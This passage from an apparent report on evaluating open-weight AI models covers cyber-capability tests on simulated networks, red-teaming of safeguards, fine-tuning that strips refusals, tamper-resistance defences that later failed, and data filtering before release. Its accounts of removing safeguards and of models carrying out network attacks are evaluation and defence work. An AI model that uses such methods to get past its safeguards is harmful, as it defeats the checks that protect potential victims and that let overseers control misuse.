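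An inconclusive test is a much bigger problem for a developer about to publish weights than for Anthropic, which could see and block those users because it hosts the model.

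## Measuring cyber capabilities and the gap between open-weight and closed models

A model's help with hacking is easier to test than its help with biology, because testers can let the model attempt the real task, rather than a harmless substitute, on computers that nobody depends on. Software can often check whether the attack worked. The tests are still artificial in some ways, but they show in fair detail how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

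### What the cyber appendix of AI 800-1 asks for

In Appendix E of its draft, which covers hacking, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to consider three ways a model could increase attacks. The model might take over time-consuming work, so each attacker can attempt more attacks (automation). It might raise the share of attempts that succeed (attainment). Or it might coach people who could not have carried out an attack before (accessibility).

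To estimate the added risk, a developer can start from the current yearly cost of a type of attack, including downtime and spending on defences, and work out how much the model would increase it. In the institute's example, a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and the added risk is a quarter of the baseline. If the same model also raised the success rate by a fifth and the number of attackers by half, the harm would grow by a factor of 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.25.

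The institute warned that real effects are rarely this simple. Each extra target may be harder to break into than the last, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. For rare disasters, it suggested using past attacks as a guide. Several of the most costly were worms, programs that spread from machine to machine on their own. It also noted that automation could make it worthwhile to attack victims that skilled criminals now ignore because the return is too low.

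The institute wanted the tests to have both breadth and depth. A model that is good at finding memory errors may be poor at finding design flaws in a login system, so a narrow set of tasks can miss a danger. The tasks also have to range from easy to very hard, or the best models will all reach the top score. Timing human experts on the same tasks helps show how hard the tasks are.

Testers should also track how much they spend on computation and use private tasks where possible. Solutions to public hacking puzzles are often online, so a model may have seen them in training or may look them up during the test.

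CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests why private tasks matter. Z.ai had placed its open-weight model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote itself and kept uncontaminated.

### Narrow tasks and simulated networks

Narrow tasks test one skill at a time. In the usual format, called "capture the flag", testers hide a piece of text in a vulnerable system, and the model passes if it finds the text within a set number of messages. In another format, the model searches a code sample for flaws that the testers already know about.

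Many capture-the-flag tasks come from human competitions. They are smaller than real software and designed to be solvable, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended them for comparisons rather than as direct estimates of real-world ability.

Testers use simulated networks, or "cyber ranges", to check whether a model can combine many skills in one long attack. They build a vulnerable network, give the model initial access and see how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

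Small error rates compound over many steps, as in a long biology project. A model that got each step right 95% of the time and could never retry would finish all 32 steps only 19% of the time. Models can retry, but one that does well on narrow tasks may still stall partway through a network attack.

Direct testing has limits even for cyber capabilities. The Last Ones has no security staff who respond to the attack, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty for the model. Tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving access) are less mature because they need human participants.

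### How far open-weight models trailed in July 2026

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured the gap in months. The institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts per task. It then identified the leading closed models with about the same success rates and counted the months between release dates.

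| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Gap | Result on The Last Ones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

UK AISI summarized these results as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new.

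The result on narrow tasks is firmer than the result on networks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with its closed counterparts at all four difficulty levels, though the hardest level had only eight tasks. It also matched the same closed models when the institute used its full set of 96 tasks and let the models process up to 20 times as much text per task. The institute had fewer networks to test with, and it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it failed to keep track of a long job.

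The institute thought its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had made no special effort to elicit their capabilities. The true gap could therefore be a little shorter.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the network cost roughly $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running the weights on one's own hardware would cost a different amount. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which partly makes up for its lower ability if failed attempts carry no penalty.

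An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which puts it four months behind. But Claude Mythos Preview came out between those two models, in April 2026, and was one of the largest jumps in ability UK AISI had seen. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57% in CAISI's tests. The UK study described how long open-weight models had taken to reach the closed models of February, so it could not be used to predict how long they would take to match Mythos Preview.

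### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The assessment is preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a small selection of tests.

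ExploitBench consists of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Models earn partial credit for milestones on the way to a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Most of the figures below come from the joint assessment. The average US score comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 achieved no full exploits.

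| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the US models. Its lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is less certain, because CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% earlier that month, so the way testers run the benchmark can change a score by a few points. The network result supports the same order. TechInformed notes that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the 11.5 steps between Kimi K3 and the US models probably represent more than a third of the work.

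Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Four closed models had already completed the attack on the same network, and the best two succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts.

The institutes switched off the external safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. In CAISI's earlier tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused exploit development presented as a technical task. Attackers could presumably avoid refusals by not stating their purpose.

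### What ten attempts can establish

One success in ten suggests a success rate of 10%, but many other rates could have produced the same result. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. Its lower end is the rate *p* at which one or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.3%

The upper end is the rate at which one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

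(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 45%

Kimi K3 might therefore complete this network anywhere from almost never to nearly half the time. An attacker who made ten further attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success if the true rate is 10%. That chance would be about 2.5% at the lower end of the interval and over 99% at the upper end.

Ten runs can distinguish models only when they differ a lot. If Kimi K3 were as good as the closed model that succeeded six times, chance would still produce a difference at least as large as the observed one in about 6% of such comparisons. For the model that succeeded seven times, the figure is about 2%. The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker, because it also includes the runs that failed.

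Kimi K3's result of no full exploits in 41 tasks looks more decisive. If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, a model with a success rate of *p* would fail all of them with probability (1 − *p*)⁴¹. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%, so 7% would be a reasonable upper limit on its success rate.

However, the tasks are not independent. All 41 concern the same software, and a model that lacks one technique may fail them all for that reason. Someone who supplied that technique, through fine-tuning or a better tool, could turn many of the failures into successes. The 7% limit also does not apply to other software, much of which is easier to break into than a modern browser.

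More runs of the network test would narrow the interval, to between 5% and 18% if the model succeeded in ten of 100 attempts. UK AISI puts the cost of a run with Claude Opus at $85, so 100 runs would cost $8,500, far less than an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people. More runs on one network would not show how the model does on a different one, so testers also need more networks.

### Tests since July

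Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached similar conclusions with different tests. Kimi K3 solved long, multi-step challenges from a set in which GLM-5.2 had solved none. It made progress on a harder set, FrontierCyber, but produced no verified solution.

Moonshot then released an upgraded model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed training data on hacking before it published the weights. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described tests on new networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. The model still performed about as well as a closed model from June, and it refused none of the tasks. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much the removal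 reduced the model's hacking skills without a version trained on the missing data for comparison.

The results also resolved the question UK AISI had left open in July. The jump in closed models' cyber capabilities that spring had reached open-weight models by November, and the institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Mythos 5 came out about four months before Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and about five months before Moonshot released that model's weights. The weight release is the important date for defenders because Moonshot gave up control of the model then.

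Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three attacks in ten attempts on a small company network called Doing Life, while Mythos 5 completed two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

The most capable closed models had already advanced further by then. A week earlier, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, which has stronger controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do this. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).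 The model's cyber safeguards were switched off, no defenders were watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave it a head start.

The same calculation as before gives these intervals:

| Model | Network | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Best closed model in the July comparison | The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
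| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Doing Life | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The two Doing Life intervals overlap almost completely, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may be somewhat better than Mythos 5 or a good deal worse. "Comparable" here means that ten runs of each model were not enough to tell them apart. The Zero Energy result is much more certain for that network, although the head start made the test slightly easier than the institute intended.

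### What the gap means for a release

UK AISI described the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model equally good at exploiting them. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If the gap of four to seven months holds, that would happen in roughly the first half of the year. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the NCSC has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

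To benefit from this time, defenders need access to the closed model and have to install the fixes. Some got access when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The U.S. AI Safety Institute pointed out that organisations are slow to install fixes and that many old systems can no longer receive updates. If a hospital depends on such a system, five months' warning helps only if the hospital can replace the system or take it off the network.

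The length of the gap does not show whether a particular release is safe. An open-weight model that trails by a year could still be dangerous if closed models were already dangerous a year ago. One that trails by a month would do little damage if even the best models were bad at hacking.

Releasing a model at the open-weight frontier closes the gap with closed models, which gives its developer another reason not to cite that gap in its favour. Defenders had time to prepare for an open-weight model at the level of Mythos 5 only until Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reason does not apply to a developer whose model is weaker than existing open-weight models, since people can already download something better.

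The tests also compare abilities with safeguards off, but most people use closed models with safeguards on. For someone who wants to break into a network, the best open-weight model may already be the best hacking tool available. It is five months behind and scores lower in every table, but a model that never refuses may be more useful than a stronger hosted one whose provider blocks the request and reports the account.

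## Testing whether safeguards hold, for hosted models and for released weights

Capability tests usually run with a model's safeguards off, so the developer has to test separately whether the safeguards prevent misuse. Safeguards can differ greatly between models of similar ability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks SaferAI set, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

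A model's refusal to answer a benchmark question is weak evidence of safety, because the tester asks only once, and someone who wants the answer will rephrase the question and try again. To learn whether safeguards hold, a developer needs a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards on its behalf.

### What makes a red team useful

Practice 4.2 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's AI 800-1 sets conditions for red-teaming. The team needs a definite goal, such as getting a hosted model to coach a beginner through a set procedure, a measure of success, and some incentive to achieve it. Any safer substitute goal must be no harder to achieve than the real one, including any difficulty the safeguards add.

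The developer should choose testers who are able to get past the safeguards. They need expertise in the relevant kind of misuse, a range of perspectives, and independence from the developer, because an employee whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to stop testing early.

The team should also know at least as much about the model as an attacker could find out, and the developer should record any information about the safeguards that it withholds from the team. People who jailbreak models share their discoveries, so a team that starts without them will do worse than the attackers it stands in for. The institute also suggested waiving the terms of service and legal liability, since outside experts might otherwise get into trouble for running the tests the developer wants.

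Developers sometimes give a testing team extra access or an easier task to make up for its limited time and money. If the team still fails to get past the safeguards, that is stronger evidence that they hold, but if it succeeds, the result is harder to interpret. For example, if the team got past a filter only because it could see how the filter scored each request, the developer still has to work out whether an outsider could do the same without the scores.

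This is why the institute asked developers to find the lowest level of access at which the team reaches its goal. If the public website is enough, any customer could reach it too. If the team needs the weights, the hosted model is fairly safe as long as the weights stay secret.

### What a failed attack shows

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get a forbidden answer from a hosted model, and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent, a true success rate of 1% would produce this result about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the developer can rule out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

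The host can make those 100 attempts harder. If its monitoring closes an account after five attempts, an attacker has only about a 5% chance of success per account and needs 20 accounts to get back to 63%. How much this helps depends on how easily one person can open 20 accounts. Testing the refusals alone would not measure this effect, so the institute suggested testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product. It also wanted developers to red-team their misuse detection from time to time after launch.

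Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that works once will probably work again, and whoever finds it can publish it. The success rate can then jump from 1% to a very high level overnight. The institute asked developers to consider whether they would hear about a new trick before the public does and, if they still control the model, how quickly they could fix the flaw.

### Adding the chance of theft

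A closed model is no longer closed if someone steals its weights, so the institute asked developers, under Objective 3 of its draft, to estimate how likely theft is and how much misuse risk it would add. They should consider who might want the weights, how skilled those people are, and whether an employee could take the weights or help an outsider do so. Security specialists can test the defences by trying to break in.

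Another invented example shows how much theft can matter. A hosted model adds 0.05 successful attacks a year while its safeguards are in place, and would add 0.5 if anyone could download it. If there is a 10% chance that a thief steals and publishes the weights, the expected figure for the following year is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

or nearly twice what the developer would report if it ignored theft. Halving the chance of theft would bring the total down to 0.0725. Halving the misuse of the hosted service would have exactly the same effect, so in this case the developer should care as much about locks as about filters.

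A thief may also keep the weights private. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model would have little reason to share it, so fewer people could misuse it, but those who could would be very capable. The calculation then needs a separate figure for that service.

The institute's security advice includes limiting which staff can access the weights, requiring two people to approve access, and monitoring for large data transfers. It also said that a developer should not build a model that relies on secrecy until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises. This is one of the most demanding recommendations in the draft because it applies before the model is finished.

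Objective 3 is relevant even to developers of open-weight models, because testing such a model properly involves making a dangerous version of it. The developer has to protect that version even if it releases the ordinary one.

### What remains once the weights are public

A developer can publish its filters along with a model, and a law-abiding company may well use them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. If someone disables them, the only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights.

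People can also alter the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that others can, for example, train the model for another purpose, combine it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or put it inside an agent that has tools, all without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. It argues that this changes the question from whether the released model is safe to whether anyone can still control what people build from it.

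Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most increase the resources needed to do it.

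Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its refusals. A company might adapt a model for customer service and publish the result without noticing that it now answers questions the original would have refused.

Assessments of open-weight models should therefore evaluate the most capable version that other people could make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that a worst-case assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning, but notes that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

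### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI provided the first full public example with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released on 5 August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable of harm as they could before its release.

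They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. Such an attacker would be close to the top of the actor tiers that Tse and colleagues later described.

The team first trained a version of the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version, with web browsing, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

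For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its own safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
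|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Set by 12 specialists | Lower | Clearly higher |
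| Four outside biology tests, on average | Not given | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not measured | Lower | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | Not measured | Both 0% | Not compared |

Refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. On the test with written answers, the released model scored zero because it always refused, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%.

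The extra training did very little to improve the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges. Making that many attempts is probably practical only for a well-resourced attacker who can try in private.

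OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, without advancing the frontier much. It said the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The study meets the institute's conditions for a red team very well on expertise, money and access, since nobody knew the model better than the company that made it. It meets the condition of independence poorly. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run the outside biology tests, but OpenAI's own staff did the fine-tuning, and their employer planned to release the model.

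### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three rival models, so they compared the most dangerous version of their own model, gpt-oss, with the others more or less as released. This overstates how much gpt-oss added, which is a safer error before a release than understating it.

Other limits of the study could make the model look safer than it was. The training data were fairly small and left some skills out; the hacking set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The agents had only basic tools. The team also did not try to restore biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, as a determined attacker might. Although the team was strong, someone with better data or later techniques could do more.

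The argument for release was that the fine-tuned model was mostly weaker than a closed model that was itself below OpenAI's threshold, and not far ahead of what people could already download. Both comparisons are now out of date. In the summer of 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. By July 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed a different network, The Last Ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, at costs of roughly $1,000.

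A developer with a leading open-weight model can no longer expect to show that the worst version of its model is weaker than a harmless reference model, because the reference models at that level are no longer clearly harmless. The developer can still compare its model with other open-weight models, but that baseline shifts as new models are released. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to high or critical levels of risk. They also expected that even small models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at the same pace.

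### The safety gap

The most useful result of a study like OpenAI's is often the difference between the model before and after tampering. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call this the safety gap and have published free software that measures it. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying how often it complies with dangerous requests by its score on a test of related but harmless knowledge. They then remove the safeguards and measure again.

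They tried this on ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models got larger. The arithmetic suggests why. In this example, with invented figures, a small and a large model both comply with 5% of dangerous requests as released and 95% after tampering:

| Model | Correct answers | Score as released | Score after tampering | Safety gap |
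|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35% | 1.8% | 33.3% | 31.5 points |
| Large | 75% | 3.8% | 71.3% | 67.5 points |

The safeguards are equally good in both models, but they hide more capability for misuse in the large one. A developer that tests the models only as released will therefore find them almost equally safe. Dombrowski and colleagues checked the published safety tests of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025 and found no sign that any of the three had tested its models under this kind of pressure.

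The measure makes weak models look more dangerous than they are, because the knowledge test is multiple choice and a model that knew nothing could still score well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The trend with size is probably real, since larger models do know more, but a score in the forties is weak evidence of what a model knows.

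### Why tests of durability went wrong

One response to tampering is to train a model to resist it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method it described as the first to withstand rigorous red-teaming. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on this defence and one other with small changes, such as a different random starting point or prompt template. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), these changes overturned the original conclusions. The defences had withstood the particular attack tested, but attackers can use others.

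*A Few Steps Further* examines a simpler problem with six defences: the protection wore away when the researchers kept the attack and its data the same and only trained for longer. They point out that the attacker chooses the length of training after the developer has set the defence and released the model.

A claim that a safeguard held means almost nothing without a statement of how hard the testers tried. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights slightly after the model has processed a small batch of text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo the existing defences within several hundred steps or fewer. Some of those defences might have passed a test that stopped after 50 steps.

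A developer should therefore report a curve showing how much dangerous ability returns after 100 training steps, 1,000 steps and so on, instead of a pass-or-fail result. Readers can then compare the curve with the budget of the adversary in the threat profile.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues tested the alternative of keeping dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats.

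The filter first checked documents against a list of keywords, which cleared more than 90% of them. A small AI model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. Another version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the keywords had flagged, about 8% of the main training text. Models trained with either version did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests unrelated to biology.

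The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted substantially through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid a rival defence, had no effect on them.

This is the best published evidence that a built-in safeguard can last, but the attack was cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least $1 million, or 10,000 times as much, while the model that attacker would be working on, gpt-oss-120b, is only about 17 times the size of the models in this study. The result shows that filtering stops a casual attacker who has the right texts, but it doesn't show how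 well filtering would work against a well-funded one.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models short scientific abstracts that contained the answers, and the filtered models used them well. A second defence, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, prevented this, and it worked better when combined with filtering. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that if an attacker can easily find the documents, the model may add little to what a search engine offers. That is true when the attacker needs a single fact, but less so when a capable model can read a hundred papers and combine them.

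OpenAI had less encouraging results with filtering. It cut several sets of biology data for gpt-oss roughly in half, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without the same cuts. The most likely explanation is that facts found in many documents remain in the data after half of those documents are removed. Casper and colleagues conclude from studies like these that filtering can work when it removes a whole scientific field, but works poorly for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity.

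Hacking is a harder case because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A model with all of that knowledge removed would be a poor programming assistant. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro gives little reason for confidence.

Filtering has to happen before training, so a company that finds a gap in its filter after a long training run may have to start again. This is a reason to forecast the risks early, as the institute recommended, and to try the filter on small models first.

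### Proportional evaluation, and who can afford it

Few developers test their open-weight models this way. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND publication from May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing practices suit closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and compare them with how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the first four approaches in full, and most met none of them.

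Some developers may do more testing than they publish, and a review of this kind would presumably miss it. But the result is so lopsided that undisclosed testing is unlikely to explain it all, and testing that nobody else can check is of limited use to people who download the model.

Proportional testing matters because a full test is expensive. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) sets out the general principle of weighing what an evaluation would reveal against the burden it imposes. If nobody has estimated a model's risk yet, plans to release it openly can count as an early sign that it needs closer testing.

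Most developers could test the effects of tampering in the usual order, starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones. They would first remove the refusals from a copy of the model and run ordinary question sets on it. Dombrowski and colleagues' software can do this for models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight high-end processors, which a university department could rent. If the altered copy still scores poorly, or clearly trails altered versions of models that are already public, the developer can reasonably stop. If it scores well, the developer needs to add specialised training, better tools and expert testers, which raises the cost towards what OpenAI spent.

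In most cases, a small laboratory should not have to spend $1 million on attacking its own model. The attacker in OpenAI's study could afford to alter a model but not to build one. If a model cost $200,000 to train, an attacker with $1 million could make an equally good one from scratch, so publishing it gives that attacker little. The relevant attackers are those with less than $200,000, and a test on their scale costs less than the model did. For a model that cost $100 million, a $1 million test adds 1% to the cost. The argument is weaker where expertise is scarcer than money, since an attacker may have the funds to train a model but nobody who knows how.

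Companies that build on someone else's weights are a difficult case. A start-up can take a powerful open-weight model, improve it at low cost and publish the result. In its most dangerous form, the new model may pose far more risk than the start-up's budget suggests. The start-up could rely on the original developer's tests if they covered tampering, but the RAND review suggests that they usually do not.

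Government institutes could do some of this work, since they already test models from many companies and have no product to launch. They would need the weights, or at least the ability to fine-tune the model, some time before public release. UK AISI and CAISI had only limited access to a hosted version when they tested Kimi K3, which would not be enough for this work.

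## Turning the assessment into a release decision

By this point the developer has a set of threat profiles, an estimate of the risk the model adds, and test results for its safeguards. It still has to decide whether to release the model, to whom and in what form. NIST and the European Commission describe the procedure in some detail, but both leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

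### Residual risk and the margin of safety

AI 800-1 has three practices for this decision. Under Practice 5.1, the developer adopts safeguards in proportion to the misuse risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wanted evidence that a safeguard works before the developer relies on it. Under Practice 5.2, the developer estimates the residual risk, the misuse risk that remains with those safeguards in place. The institute suggested another round of red-teaming if the developer adds a safeguard at this late stage, since the earlier result no longer describes the product.

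The institute asked developers to record the risk of each deployment separately, considering how many people it would reach and how much access they would get. A company that plans to offer a model as a hosted service in spring and release its weights for download in autumn therefore needs two risk estimates.

Under Practice 5.3, the developer checks whether the residual risk is within its own risk tolerance. If the risk is too high, the developer can add safeguards, take more time to improve the estimate, or release the model to fewer people. The institute also favored releases that produce real-world evidence at little risk, such as offering a model through an API before publishing its weights. If no practical safeguard would be enough, the developer may have to delay development itself.

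The institute advised developers to leave a margin of safety, because the real risk may turn out higher than estimated. After a release, attackers keep learning how to get more out of a model and bypass its safeguards. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

The institute gave no formula for the margin. A developer could double its estimate or use the upper end of a confidence interval, and the results can differ a lot. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the upper end of the interval for the main outcome was more than three times the central figure, so doubling would not have covered the uncertainty.

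### A tolerance that each developer sets for itself

AI 800-1 sets no threshold for acceptable risk. The institute noted that a developer's risk tolerance may reflect its legal obligations and may change if, for example, the model's expected benefits grow. The glossary defines a margin of safety but not a risk tolerance. Two companies with identical evidence could reach opposite decisions and both be following the guidance.

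At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and 27 countries and the EU announced that they would work on thresholds too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, advises companies and governments on how to set them. It recommends thresholds that have adequate margins of safety and are agreed among several groups of stakeholders, and it favors setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now over waiting for better ones. It provides a template but leaves it to others to decide where the red lines should be.

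Five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, doubted that estimates of risk should decide a release at all. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, argued in their own names that such estimates were still too unreliable. They proposed working in two stages:

1. Set a risk threshold, in terms of the probability and severity of harm, and use it to work out which capabilities would be dangerous.
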